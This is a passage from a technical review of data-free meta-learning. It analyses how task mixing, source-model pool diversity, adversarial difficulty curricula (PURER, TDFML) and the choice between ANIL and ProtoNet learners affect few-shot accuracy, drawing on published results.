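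R and U limit how complicated the representations are, and ρ is a technical constant. A smaller γ gives a smaller gap. Mixing across tasks lowers γ more than mixing within a task, because representations vary more across all tasks than within any one task. A similar result holds for a simplified ProtoNet with a single linear layer.

The first result also holds for synthetic tasks, because it approximates the loss on whatever examples the learner receives, whether or not they are photographs. But the penalty then depends on the synthetic images, so it restrains the learner most in directions where those images produce large representations, which may differ from the directions where photographs produce them.

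The second result does not carry over in a useful form. It assumes that training tasks and new tasks are independent draws from the same distribution. A data-free learner trains on synthetic tasks and faces real ones. Write R_real and R_syn for its expected loss on each kind, and R̂_syn for its loss on the synthetic tasks it trained on. Then

$$R_{\text{real}} - \hat{R}_{\text{syn}} = \big(R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{syn}}\big) + \big(R_{\text{syn}} - \hat{R}_{\text{syn}}\big)$$

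The theorem limits only the second bracket. The first is the error added by training on synthetic images, and mixing those images with each other adds no information about photographs. The learner trained on real data scored 9 to 18 points higher than TDFML's, which suggests that the first bracket is large.

The independence assumption is doubtful too. TDFML's generation loss favours images that are difficult for the current learner, so each new task depends on the learner's earlier training. The theorem also does not count mixed tasks as additional tasks. For a pool of 100 source models, |I| stays at 100 even though the method could form millions of mixtures, and mixing does not change the last term of the bound.

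The argument also doesn't address forgetting, because it doesn't depend on the order of the tasks. Nor does the theorem cover combination, which contributes most to TDFML's performance. The evidence that interpolated tasks stop the decline in accuracy therefore comes from Hu and colleagues' own experiments.

Yao and colleagues' cross-domain experiments are the closest test of mixing when training and test tasks differ, though they used only real images. They trained ProtoNet on the small version of miniImageNet and tested it on skin-disease photographs, then did the reverse. MLTI raised accuracy in both directions, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Mixing can still help when the test tasks come from a different dataset, but it added less than the five points it did when they came from the same one.

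## How much does the diversity of the source models matter?

Task combination makes new tasks from the classes in a pool of source models, but it cannot add a class that none of them learned. Papers on data-free meta-learning often recommend a more diverse pool for this reason, but they use "diversity" to mean three different things: the number of source models, the share of the available classes that at least one model learned (class coverage), and differences between the models' training datasets or architectures. The distinction matters when expanding a pool, because someone with 100 classifiers might be able to download 600 more of the same kind but might do better with a few trained on other kinds of picture.

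### What more models bring

Hu and colleagues trained PURER on pools of two, six and 13 source models, each a 5-way CIFAR-FS classifier. Accuracy on real 5-way tasks rose from 34.28% to 36.78% to 38.66% with one shot, and from 45.40% to 47.71% to 51.95% with five shots. Going from two models to 13 therefore added 4.38 and 6.55 points. This was less than the gain from the first two models, which covered at most ten classes but put PURER about six and 11 points above the from-scratch baseline in the TDFML paper.

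In the TDFML paper, Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger pools. The table gives BEST accuracies (%) on CIFAR-FS for TDFML without mixup. The two coverage columns are calculated assuming that each source model's classes are a random five of the 64 training classes.

| Source models | Classes covered | Pairs of classes that share a model | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 5% | 38.32 | 49.83 |
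| 50 | 98% | 22% | 39.15 | 52.41 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 39% | 40.80 | 57.11 |

On 5-shot tasks, using 100 source models beats training from scratch by 22 points, and ten models are enough for 15 of those points. A larger pool also makes training slightly more stable, with the 5-shot gap between BEST and LAST accuracy falling from 2.6 points with ten models to 1.4 with 100.

In *Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning* (Sun et al., 2026), where source models label real images, 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet improved until the pool held about 700 models. If every source model labelled the same 100 images, as in the study's standard set-up, the extra models added only new ways of sorting those images into five groups.

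### Why accuracy rises after every class is covered

Class coverage grows quickly while the pool is small, because each new random 5-way classifier has a fair chance of adding classes, but by about 50 models almost none are left to add. The table poorly fits Hu and colleagues' claim that coverage and accuracy follow closely matching curves. Going from ten to 50 models added 42 points of coverage and 2.6 points of 5-shot accuracy, while going from 50 to 100 added about two points of coverage and 4.7 points of accuracy.

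Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024) saw the same thing with a different method in *Task Groupings Regularization*. A little over 50 models covered all the CIFAR-FS classes, but accuracy kept improving up to 100 models, the largest pool they tried. They think the extra models give a fuller picture of each class, while the TDFML paper attributes the gain to richer information about how classes relate to each other.

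Both explanations make sense in terms of pairs of classes. Synthetic images of apples generated from a source model need only the features that separate apples from the model's other four classes, so they may be more detailed if one of those classes is pears. A 5-way classifier covers ten of the 2,016 pairs that 64 classes form, so 100 random models cover only about 39% of the pairs.

By the same calculation, about 97% of pairs share at least one model when the pool has 700 models. Sun and colleagues' accuracy stopped improving at roughly that pool size. The agreement may be a coincidence, since they measured only 1-shot tasks on one dataset, and a larger pool has other advantages. For example, it holds more independently trained copies of every class, so the quirks of any one model matter less.

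### What transfer-learning theory predicts

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, give a bound on the error of a learner that reuses features across tasks. The learner first fits one shared representation h, together with a separate small function f for each of t training tasks with n examples each. It then keeps h and fits a new f to m examples of a new task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most about

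$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H})+t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

C(𝓗) measures how complicated the representation can be, and C(𝓕) does the same for the small functions. In a network like ANIL's, 𝓗 would correspond to all the layers but the last and 𝓕 to the last layer. The second term is the error from learning the new task from its few examples. The first is the error from an imperfect representation, and it depends on ν, the diversity of the training tasks, which measures how well they cover the space of features. If ν is small, some features hardly affect the training tasks, so a learner can do well on those tasks while getting these features wrong, and then need them for a new task.

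The fraction under the first root equals C(𝓗)/(nt) + C(𝓕)/n. More tasks reduce only the first term, so the benefit of extra tasks levels off when the number of examples per task is fixed. An earlier bound by Maurer and colleagues shrank only as the number of tasks grew, which implied that more examples per task could not help.

Task combination can form 252 different 5-way tasks from a pool of only ten classes, which makes t large. However, for a learner like ProtoNet, which compares class averages, all 252 tasks depend on the differences between the same ten averages. These differences span at most nine directions, while a Conv4's feature vector for a CIFAR-FS image has 128 dimensions. Recombining the ten classes cannot raise ν beyond what those nine directions allow, so 1/ν stays large however many tasks the learner sees. With 64 classes, the differences can span up to 63 directions.

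This argument favours coverage over numbers, but it has two weaknesses. First, the formula is an upper bound, so a small ν weakens the guarantee but the learner may still do well. Second, Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that inputs in all tasks come from the same distribution. Pseudo-tasks break this assumption because each source model yields images of its own classes with its own texture.

### Experiments in which diversity did not help

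Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022) tested the idea on real data in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*. They trained six meta-learners, including MAML and ProtoNet, and changed only how they sampled the training tasks. They used Omniglot, miniImageNet, tieredImageNet and parts of Meta-Dataset, a collection of several image datasets, and evaluated every learner on the same 1,024 test tasks.

The paper measures a task's diversity by representing each class as a vector and calculating the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two vectors of length one, this is 1 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are identical. A similar calculation over whole batches of tasks gives each sampling method a score, scaled so that ordinary random sampling scores 1.

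| Sampling method | Diversity score on Omniglot |
|---|---|
| One task, repeated throughout training | 0.00 |
| One batch of tasks, repeated throughout training | 0.00 |
| One new task per batch | 0.00 |
| One new task per batch, copied to fill the batch | about 0 |
| Random sampling | 1.00 |
| Half the batch drawn from the hardest tasks so far | 1.69 |
| Most varied classes, judged by the model in training | 12.40 |
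| Most varied classes, judged by a pre-trained ProtoNet | 12.86 |

The two methods with scores above 12 did not significantly improve on random sampling and sometimes performed worse. Kumar and colleagues also conclude that repeating a handful of tasks gives performance similar to random sampling. But on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot and miniImageNet tasks, they report that every alternative scored significantly below random sampling, apart from the exceptions they mark.

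These results don't necessarily contradict the bound, because the score and ν measure different things. A learner that gets one new random task per batch has a score of zero, even though it sees every class during training. Tasks whose classes are very unlike each other score highly. But telling a fox from a train takes less refined features than telling a fox from a wolf, so the highest-scoring tasks may be among the least instructive.

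Training on a single repeated task is the closest parallel to using a tiny model pool, and it helps to explain why PURER did so well with two source models. A small network may learn much of what it needs from a few classes. The parallel is limited, however, because Kumar and colleagues drew new photographs of the same classes in every episode, while a learner with two source models has only what inversion can recover from them. A firmer lesson for data-free learning is that a user with a large random pool has little reason to search for the most dissimilar classes.

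### When source models pull in different directions

A diverse pool can also do harm, because training on one task may hurt performance on another. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two tasks' losses with respect to the learner's parameters. A small step of size α against g₁ changes the second loss by about −α g₁·g₂. If g₁·g₂ is negative, the step increases the second loss, and the two tasks conflict.

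Suppose a learner has two parameters, and its losses on two tasks have gradients g₁ = (4, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The gradients conflict, since their inner product is −3. Averaging the losses, the usual remedy, gives the gradient (1.5, 1). To first order, a step of size 0.1 against it lowers the first loss by 0.7 and raises the second by 0.05, so the step favours the task with the larger gradient.

FREE, the method with the shared generator, reduces such conflicts by working through tasks in sequence. It copies the learner, takes one distillation step on each of four pseudo-tasks in turn, and then moves the original learner towards the result. Each step starts where the last one ended, so its gradient already reflects the previous task. For two tasks, averaged over both orders and ignoring terms in α², the steps add up to movement against

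$$g_1+g_2-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\,(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

The first two terms lower both losses. The last term pushes the learner towards parameters where the inner product is larger, which means the tasks agree more. Wei and colleagues tracked the inner product during training and found that it rose with this method and stayed lower with averaged losses. On CIFAR-FS, the sequential method scored 1.7 points higher than averaging with one shot and 3.0 points higher with five.

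FREE's advantage over averaging depended on the number of source models. With few models, averaging did well and sometimes beat FREE, but its accuracy began to fall as the pool grew. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to accumulating conflicts. If they are right, adding models can hurt a learner that does nothing about conflict. But TDFML has no alignment step and gained from every increase up to 100 models. It adapts to a support set before each outer update, which may matter more than alignment.

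Some of the conflict probably comes from the order of the source models' classes rather than from what the models learned. In FREE's distillation steps, the learner gets no support set, so it cannot tell which output stands for which class. The gradients from two source models would therefore conflict at the last layer even if both had learned the same five classes in a different order.

Wei and colleagues also fed ten images of one class to ten CIFAR-FS models and found that the features were widely scattered. This is also weak evidence of conflict, because separately trained networks order their filters differently. *Task Groupings Regularization* uses a better measure, centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks arrange the same images relative to each other and does not depend on filter order. This measure also shows large differences between the models, especially among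 those trained on CUB's bird species and among ResNet-50s.

### Grouping models that disagree

*Task Groupings Regularization* treats conflict between source models as useful up to a point. Wei and colleagues argue that similar source models conflict less but produce overlapping images, which makes the learner more likely to overfit. They support this with an error bound that has one term for overfitting and one for conflict. The overfitting term shrinks as the number of training examples N grows, and they argue that similar models effectively reduce N because their images overlap. The conflict term grows with the difference between learners trained on each source model separately. The bound concerns error on the source models' synthetic images, so it cannot predict accuracy on photographs of new classes.

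Their method puts dissimilar models together and then makes them agree:

1. Invert each source model into 600 images per class.
2. Pass the images through a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, and record how sensitive its predictions are to each of its weights. The resulting list of numbers (the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix) describes the source model's task.
3. Compare the lists and cluster the 100 models into five groups, so that the most dissimilar ones fall into the same group.
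4. In each training round, pick a group, draw four models from it, and generate a pseudo-task from each.
5. Update the learner with a gradient that also penalises disagreement among the four tasks.

For step 5, each task i computes its gradient at a slightly shifted point, θ − β(ḡ − gᵢ), where ḡ is the average of the m tasks' gradients. The average of these shifted gradients is, up to terms in β²,

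$$\bar g+\frac{\beta}{2m}\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{i}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2$$

The second term favours parameters at which the gradients are similar, without computing second derivatives. Like TDFML, the method stores 20 tasks and trains on combinations of their classes.

The full method is among the most accurate data-free methods, with accuracies of 43.58% and 57.49% on CIFAR-FS and 36.20% and 49.00% on miniImageNet. On 5-shot miniImageNet tasks it beats TDFML by five points. Most of its lead over other methods doesn't come from grouping, though. A version without grouping or the penalty scored 41.84% and 55.01% on CIFAR-FS and 34.96% and 47.24% on miniImageNet, already about four points or more above BiDf-MKD. Grouping and the penalty together add between one and three points.

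To test whether dissimilar models really belong together, Wei and colleagues also grouped the most similar ones and left everything else the same.

| Models grouped by | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | CUB, 1-shot | CUB, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 43.54 | 55.71 | 35.82 | 48.73 | 33.50 | 46.77 |
| Dissimilarity | 43.58 | 57.49 | 36.20 | 49.00 | 33.87 | 47.37 |

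Grouping dissimilar models together gave better results in all six settings, but in five of them the gain was at most 0.6 points, within the margins of error. The number of groups also made little difference, as 5-shot accuracy stayed between 48.02% and 49.37% for one to nine groups, with no clear trend. Penalising disagreement seems to raise accuracy by a point or two, and the choice of which models to group together seems to matter much less.

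### Mixed datasets and mixed architectures

The most obvious way to make a pool diverse is to train its models on different datasets, and the FREE and Task Groupings papers both test this. Each of the 100 source models learned five classes from CIFAR-FS, miniImageNet or CUB, and the test tasks came from all three datasets. In the table, "separate pools" is a method's average accuracy (%) over the three datasets when each dataset has its own pool of 100 models.

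| Method | Separate pools, 1-shot | Mixed pool, 1-shot | Separate pools, 5-shot | Mixed pool, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.64 | 24.85 | 30.92 | 28.35 |
| PURER | 33.29 | 29.67 | 44.58 | 37.96 |
| BiDf-MKD | 33.31 | 31.44 | 45.93 | 40.96 |
| FREE | 34.70 | 31.51 | 49.04 | 44.04 |
| Task Groupings | 37.88 | 32.04 | 51.29 | 44.88 |

Every method does worse with the mixed pool. Random uses no source models, yet it also drops by two to three points, so the mixed test must be somewhat harder in itself. The inversion methods lose more than Random, by up to about four points. One likely reason is that a mixed pool of 100 holds only about 33 models from each dataset, so the added diversity leaves fewer models relevant to any one test task.

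Both papers report large gains over Random here. FREE gains 6.66 points with one shot and 15.69 with five, and Task Groupings gains 7.19 and 16.53. Over BiDf-MKD, the best earlier method, FREE gains 0.07 points with one shot and 3.08 with five, and Task Groupings gains 0.60 and 3.92. Methods designed to reconcile different domains therefore have no measurable advantage over BiDf-MKD on 1-shot tasks.

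The TDFML paper also describes a pool drawn from four datasets, but the accuracies it reports for the full method match its single-dataset results to the second decimal in all eight settings, so they cannot show the effect of mixing the datasets.

Mixing architectures makes hardly any difference. In the next table, the mixed pools contain Conv4s, ResNet-10s and ResNet-18s in roughly equal numbers, all trained on CIFAR-FS, and the learner is always a Conv4.

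| Method | All Conv4, 1-shot | Mixed, 1-shot | All Conv4, 5-shot | Mixed, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURER | 38.66 | 39.15 | 51.95 | 49.08 |
| BiDf-MKD | 37.66 | 38.08 | 51.16 | 50.58 |
| FREE | 39.13 | 39.63 | 52.58 | 52.12 |
| TDFML | 40.80 | 41.94 | 57.11 | 57.02 |
| Task Groupings | 43.58 | 44.18 | 57.49 | 57.15 |

All five methods gain about a point or less from mixing architectures with one shot and lose a little with five. Only PURER's 5-shot loss is clearly larger than the margins of error. Sun and colleagues also found little difference on miniImageNet, where their method scored 33.1% and 48.1% with four architectures and 33.6% and 48.7% with Conv4s alone. A user can therefore combine downloaded models of different designs without much risk, but should not expect the variety to improve accuracy.

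### Diversity or sheer quantity?

Most of these experiments add models and classes together. The Task Groupings paper has the only direct test that holds the number of models fixed. Wei and colleagues took one Conv4 that had learned five CIFAR-FS classes and measured what a second model added. They define the accuracy gain as

$$AG = P\big(\theta(M_{bas},M_{aux})\big)-P\big(\theta(M_{bas})\big)$$

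where P is accuracy on real test tasks, θ(·) is the learner trained on the synthetic images of the models in brackets, M_bas is the first model and M_aux the second. They tried 60 second models, ten for each possible number of classes in common with the first, from none to five.

Adding a second model with the same five classes gave no significant gain. Models that shared some of the classes helped more, but models that shared none reduced performance, even though they doubled the number of classes covered. A test with different architectures showed a similar pattern. Pairing the Conv4 with a ResNet-50, the architecture least similar to it, worked less well than pairing it with smaller ResNets.

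The effects are small, between about −1 and 2.5 points. The learner trained on tasks from both models, but the experiment left out tasks that combined the two models' classes, which most methods depend on. Two models with no class in common therefore gave the learner only two unrelated tasks.

Results from larger pools are only indirect evidence about diversity. TDFML gained 4.7 points between 50 and 100 models, but 50 models already covered almost all the classes, so something other than new classes produced the gain. It could be new pairings of classes or more copies of each class from independently trained models. One test would be to compare 100 models trained on 20 groups of five classes, with five models per group, against 100 models trained on 100 groups that cover the same classes. If the two pools did equally well, the number of models, not new pairings, would explain the gain.

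The number of models in a pool can be a misleading measure of its size. Hu and colleagues downloaded four models from public repositories, trained on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, CUB and a set of 102 flower species, which together have 602 classes. A hundred 5-way classifiers trained on CIFAR-FS have 500 outputs, but these represent only 64 distinct classes. The four models were also trained on some of the test classes, since CIFAR-100 and MSCOCO, one of the test datasets, both include apples, bicycles and clocks. This overlap may partly explain their good results.

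## Should the synthetic tasks be made harder as training goes on?

Even with a fixed pool of source models, inversion can produce many different images of the same five classes. PURER and TDFML both use this to favour images that the current learner gets wrong, so that it spends less time on tasks it has already mastered.

### What counts as a hard task

In the PURER paper, Hu and colleagues define the difficulty of the current synthetic images 𝓓 as the learner's average loss on tasks drawn from them:

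$$\mathbb{E}_{T\in\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{outer}(T;\theta)\big]$$

The outer loss is the learner's loss on the query set after it has adapted to the support set. The loss is 0.22 if the adapted learner assigns 80% probability to the right class, and 2.30 if it assigns only 10%.

Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty*, apply the same definition of difficulty to real photographs. This measure depends on the learner, but they found that largely the same tasks are hard for different learners. They trained small networks with four meta-learning algorithms and ranked 10,000 miniImageNet test tasks by difficulty. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.65 for every pair of algorithms. Between a four-layer network and a 12-layer one, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.72.

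This agreement may not extend to synthetic tasks. Real tasks are often hard because their classes look alike, which affects every learner. A method that adjusts pixels to raise one learner's loss could exploit a weakness specific to that learner. The loss also doesn't indicate why the learner made a mistake. A fox that looks like a wolf and a fox covered in a meaningless texture can both produce a loss of 2.30, but the learner can learn something useful about photographs only from the first.

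### PURER's curriculum

Training that moves from easy to hard examples is called a curriculum. PURER's works as follows:

1. For the first 4,000 iterations, the method ignores difficulty. Each iteration takes one gradient step on the images to lower the inversion loss, then trains the learner on four tasks drawn from them.
2. After that, the method also monitors the learner's results on each batch of four tasks. If the total loss has not fallen, or the accuracy has not risen, for six iterations in a row, it turns on what Hu and colleagues call the gradient switch.
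3. While the switch is on, each image update lowers the inversion loss minus λ times the outer loss. The gradient of the outer loss passes back through the learner to the pixels with its sign reversed, so the images change in a direction that makes the learner do worse.
4. The learner trains on the new images. Once its results improve, the switch turns off.

Hu and colleagues summarise this as a min-max problem, in which the learner and the images have opposing goals:

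$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\in\mathcal{D}}\big[-\mathcal{L}_{inv}(\mathcal{D})+\mathbb{I}(\Omega)\,\mathcal{L}_{outer}(T;\theta)\big]$$

Ω is the feedback from the learner, and 𝕀(Ω) is 1 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off. The formula leaves out the weight λ, which is 10 in the experiments. In the actual algorithm, the learner trains at every iteration and the switch affects only the images, but the formula, read literally, gives the learner nothing to minimise while the switch is off.

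On 5-way miniImageNet tasks, the curriculum raised 1-shot accuracy from 28.02% to 29.11% and 5-shot accuracy from 33.77% to 36.70%, gains of 1.09 and 2.93 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so two scores could differ by about 0.8 points just because of which test tasks were chosen. The 5-shot gain is clearly larger than that, but the 1-shot gain is only slightly larger. When PURER's test-time calibration was used both with and without the curriculum, the curriculum's gains were 1.28 points for 1-shot and 4.20 points for 5-shot.

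The curriculum does not cure the overfitting that appeared without it, since full PURER's accuracy also falls late in training.

One possible weakness of PURER's rule is that it can reinforce itself. Harder images raise the learner's loss, which the rule counts as a lack of improvement, so it keeps calling for harder images until the learner makes progress. The rule also ignores how high the loss is. A learner stuck at 0.1 has probably mastered its tasks, while one stuck at 1.61, the loss from guessing in a 5-way task, has learned nothing from them, yet PURER makes the images harder for both.

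### A rule that can also make tasks easier

TDFML has no switch. Its generator always minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls}+\mathcal{R}-\lambda_{task}\,\mathcal{L}_{task}$$

where 𝓛_cls is the classification loss, 𝓡 is the batch-normalisation penalty and 𝓛_task is the learner's outer loss. The last part is the adversarial term. Its weight λ_task is 0.1 in the main experiments.

In an additional experiment, Hu and colleagues let the weight change during training. They average the change in training loss over the last K = 20 steps, then move the weight by a small amount η = 0.0001:

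$$\Delta\bar{L}^{(t)}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(L^{(t-k)}-L^{(t-k-1)}\big),\qquad \lambda_{task}^{(t+1)}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_{task}^{(t)}-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta\bar{L}^{(t)})\big)$$

The weight goes up when the loss has been falling, which makes the next tasks harder, and goes down when the loss has been rising. Hu and colleagues also intend a stalled loss to make tasks easier, whereas in PURER it makes them harder. The new rule corrects itself, because tasks that are too hard raise the loss and so reduce the weight.

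The average is less smooth than it looks because the intermediate losses in the sum cancel, leaving (L⁽ᵗ⁾ − L⁽ᵗ⁻²⁰⁾)/20. The rule therefore compares only two individual loss values. The rule also acts slowly. A weight that starts at 0.1 takes 1,000 updates in the same direction to reach zero.

Feedback improved accuracy in all eight combinations of two learners (ANIL and ProtoNet), two datasets and two numbers of shots. The gains ranged from 0.82 to 1.18 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.7 to 0.8 points, so a gain of about one point could be chance in any one setting. The eight gains together are better evidence than any one alone, but the margins don't include variation between training runs.

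The gains are also more similar than they would normally be if the two versions had been tested on separate samples of tasks. If Hu and colleagues used the same 600 tasks for both, that would explain the similarity and make the gains more credible. They report only BEST accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether feedback makes training more stable.

### How much does the weight matter?

Hu and colleagues also trained TDFML with four fixed weights on the adversarial term. The figures are accuracies (%) on 5-way CIFAR-FS tasks, with ProtoNet as the learner.

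| Weight λ_task | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.02 | 56.40 |
| 0.1 | 41.91 | 58.25 |
| 0.01 | 40.25 | 57.30 |
| 0.001 | 40.57 | 56.90 |

A thousandfold change in the adversarial term's weight moves accuracy by less than two points. Hu and colleagues present this as a sign that the method is easy to tune, but it also suggests that the term contributes little. At a weight of 0.001, an outer loss of 2 adds only 0.002 to the generator's objective, yet accuracy is only about 1.3 points below the best setting. Part of that difference may be noise, since the best of four noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. The table has no row for a weight of zero, which would measure the term's contribution directly.

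PURER is more sensitive than TDFML to its weight λ. When Hu and colleagues lowered λ from 10 to 0.5, 5-shot accuracy on CIFAR-FS fell from 51.95% to 48.91%, though 1-shot accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. PURER is probably more sensitive because it has few other sources of variety, while TDFML also trains on combined and mixed tasks, which give the learner many unfamiliar problems.

### The costs of difficulty

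The adversarial term contributes to the forgetting that TDFML tries to prevent. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the drift in PURER's tasks to this term, which raises the learner's loss and so makes the images harder over time, for example by giving an apple and a flower a similar shape, colour and background. Replaying old tasks is therefore more important when a method makes tasks harder.

Making the tasks harder can also make the images less realistic. The inversion loss limits how strange they can become, but many unnatural images have a low inversion loss, and the adversarial term favours the ones on which the learner does worst. *Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning* avoids this risk by labelling real images, though its labels can be poor.

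*Meta-learning with an Adaptive Task Scheduler* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which uses real data, offers a way to separate useful difficulty from noise by comparing the gradients of the support-set and query-set losses. If a task has a high query loss but its two gradients point in similar directions, learning from the support set helps with the query set, so the task is probably just hard. If the gradients point in different directions, the support set may be misleading, for example because its labels are wrong.

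For a learner that adapts by one gradient step of size α, the outer loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(D^{q};\theta)-\alpha\,\big\langle\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(D^{s};\theta),\,\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(D^{q};\theta)\big\rangle$$

An adversarial term can therefore raise the outer loss in two ways. It can make the query images harder to classify from the start, or it can make the support and query gradients disagree, as they do in a noisy task, so that the support set no longer helps. Generation could guard against the second effect by also rewarding agreement between the gradients, which needs no real images, but PURER and TDFML use only the loss.

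### Do harder tasks help on real data?

Researchers who have real data can make tasks harder without changing any image, by choosing classes that are easy to confuse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Task Sampling for Meta-Learning*, point out that a corgi is hard to recognise among Akitas and poodles but easy among cars and people, so difficulty belongs to pairs of classes. Their method keeps a score C(i, j) for each pair and updates it after each task containing both:

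$$C(i,j)\leftarrow C(i,j)^{\tau}\,e^{\alpha\,\bar{p}(i,j)}$$

Here p̄(i, j) measures how much probability the learner gives to class i for images of class j, and to class j for images of class i. The setting τ controls how fast old scores fade, and α controls the effect of new mistakes. The method then draws groups of classes with high scores. Liu and colleagues report consistent gains on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, and better results with hard pairs than with easy ones.

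Later tests are less favourable. Arnold and colleagues compared five methods of choosing tasks across 24 settings, covering several learners, two networks and two datasets. The table shows how often each method was among the best, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

| Tasks used for training | Among the best, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread over all difficulties | 19 |
| Ordinary random sampling | 10 |
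| Curriculum from easy to hard | 9 |
| Easier half only | 4 |
| Harder half only | 4 |

Random sampling produces mostly tasks of medium difficulty, so sampling evenly across difficulty levels gives more weight to very easy and very hard ones. *Exploring intra-task relations to improve meta-learning algorithms* (2023) similarly concludes, for MAML and ProtoNet, that an even mix of random and hard tasks helps learners generalise. In *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023), by contrast, training on the easiest group of tasks gave better results on most datasets, though not consistently.

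Some of the disagreement comes from the quality and number of the tasks. When Yao and colleagues trained ANIL on miniImageNet with wrong support-set labels in 60% of the tasks, Liu and colleagues' sampler scored 41.86% with one shot and 54.63% with five, no better than random sampling (41.67% and 55.80%). With clean labels but only 16 training classes, it scored 34.69% and 46.86%, about a point above random sampling.

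Yao and colleagues' own scheduler, a small network that learns which tasks to pick, was the most accurate in both experiments. It mostly picked low-loss tasks when labels were noisy and high-loss tasks when there were few classes. It learns from accuracy on clean validation tasks, which someone with only pre-trained models does not have.

Si, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning with Heterogeneous Tasks*, found that training on the eight tasks with the highest loss in each batch of 16 gave better test accuracy than training on all 16. But tasks with wrong labels, or from an unrelated group of classes, also tended to have high losses, and including them lowered accuracy. Their method therefore drops both the easiest tasks and the few with the highest loss.

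Data-free learning has few tasks, which is a reason to make them harder, but its imperfect images call for caution. The real-data results suggest using a range of difficulties instead of raising the difficulty steadily. TDFML's schedule provides both a range and a rise by moving from the easier kind of task to the harder, and it beat training on either combined tasks or mixed tasks alone.

A data-free method could also borrow Liu and colleagues' approach of picking easily confused classes when it combines stored tasks. This would make tasks harder without making any image less natural. However, the two classes a learner confuses most may be the same class learned by two source models, and a sampler that selects hard pairs would choose them repeatedly unless it were designed to avoid such duplicates.

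## Do gradient-based and metric-based learners behave differently here?

Any of the synthetic tasks described so far can train either kind of meta-learner. In the TDFML paper, Hu and colleagues tested TDFML and PURER with ANIL, which adapts its last layer by gradient descent, and with ProtoNet, which compares query images with class averages. ProtoNet was usually a percentage point or two more accurate.

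### The paired results

The table gives accuracies (%) on real 5-way tasks for TDFML with task combination and no mixup.

| Dataset and shots | ANIL, BEST | ProtoNet, BEST | ANIL, LAST | ProtoNet, LAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 40.39 | 40.80 | 39.69 | 40.28 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 55.31 | 57.11 | 52.92 | 55.69 |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 32.58 | 32.61 | 29.76 | 31.97 |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 43.63 | 42.93 | 42.45 | 41.28 |
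| VGG-Flower, 1-shot | 55.28 | 57.31 | 54.86 | 56.79 |
| VGG-Flower, 5-shot | 69.03 | 71.12 | 68.52 | 70.60 |
| CUB, 1-shot | 35.65 | 37.47 | 34.32 | 36.67 |
| CUB, 5-shot | 47.24 | 48.68 | 46.28 | 47.64 |

ProtoNet's BEST accuracy is higher than ANIL's by about two points on VGG-Flower, by 1.4 to 1.8 on CUB, and by 0.4 and 1.8 on CIFAR-FS. The two are level on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, and ANIL is 0.7 points ahead on 5-shot ones. Each score has a margin of error of 0.7 to 0.8 points, so two equally good learners tested on separate draws of tasks could differ by about 1.1 points. Five of the eight differences are larger than that.

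The next table shows ProtoNet's lead over ANIL in points, for both methods and for the same learners trained on real photographs. A negative number means ANIL did better.

| Dataset and shots | PURER, BEST | PURER, LAST | TDFML, BEST | TDFML, LAST | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 1.04 | −0.71 | 1.80 | 2.77 | 3.20 |
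| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 2.21 | 1.62 |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 0.22 | 1.72 | −0.70 | −1.17 | 2.99 |
| VGG-Flower, 1-shot | 2.56 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.93 | not reported |
| VGG-Flower, 5-shot | 0.75 | 1.97 | 2.09 | 2.08 | not reported |
| CUB, 1-shot | 0.33 | 2.18 | 1.82 | 2.35 | not reported |
| CUB, 5-shot | 2.02 | 3.24 | 1.44 | 1.36 | not reported |

ProtoNet outperforms ANIL in 29 of the 32 comparisons on synthetic tasks. Its average lead is about one point in BEST accuracy and 1.5 in LAST accuracy, with both PURER and TDFML. The two learners forget by similar amounts. With PURER, ANIL loses 8.3 points on average between BEST and LAST, and ProtoNet loses 7.8.

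Because the learners differ so little, they explain only a small part of the differences between methods. BiDf-MKD trains with MAML, as does FREE on its replayed tasks, while TDFML's main scores come from ProtoNet. TDFML with ANIL still beats BiDf-MKD by 2.7 points on 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks and 4.2 on 5-shot ones, even when BiDf-MKD can use the source models' true gradients.

### Do synthetic tasks change the ranking?

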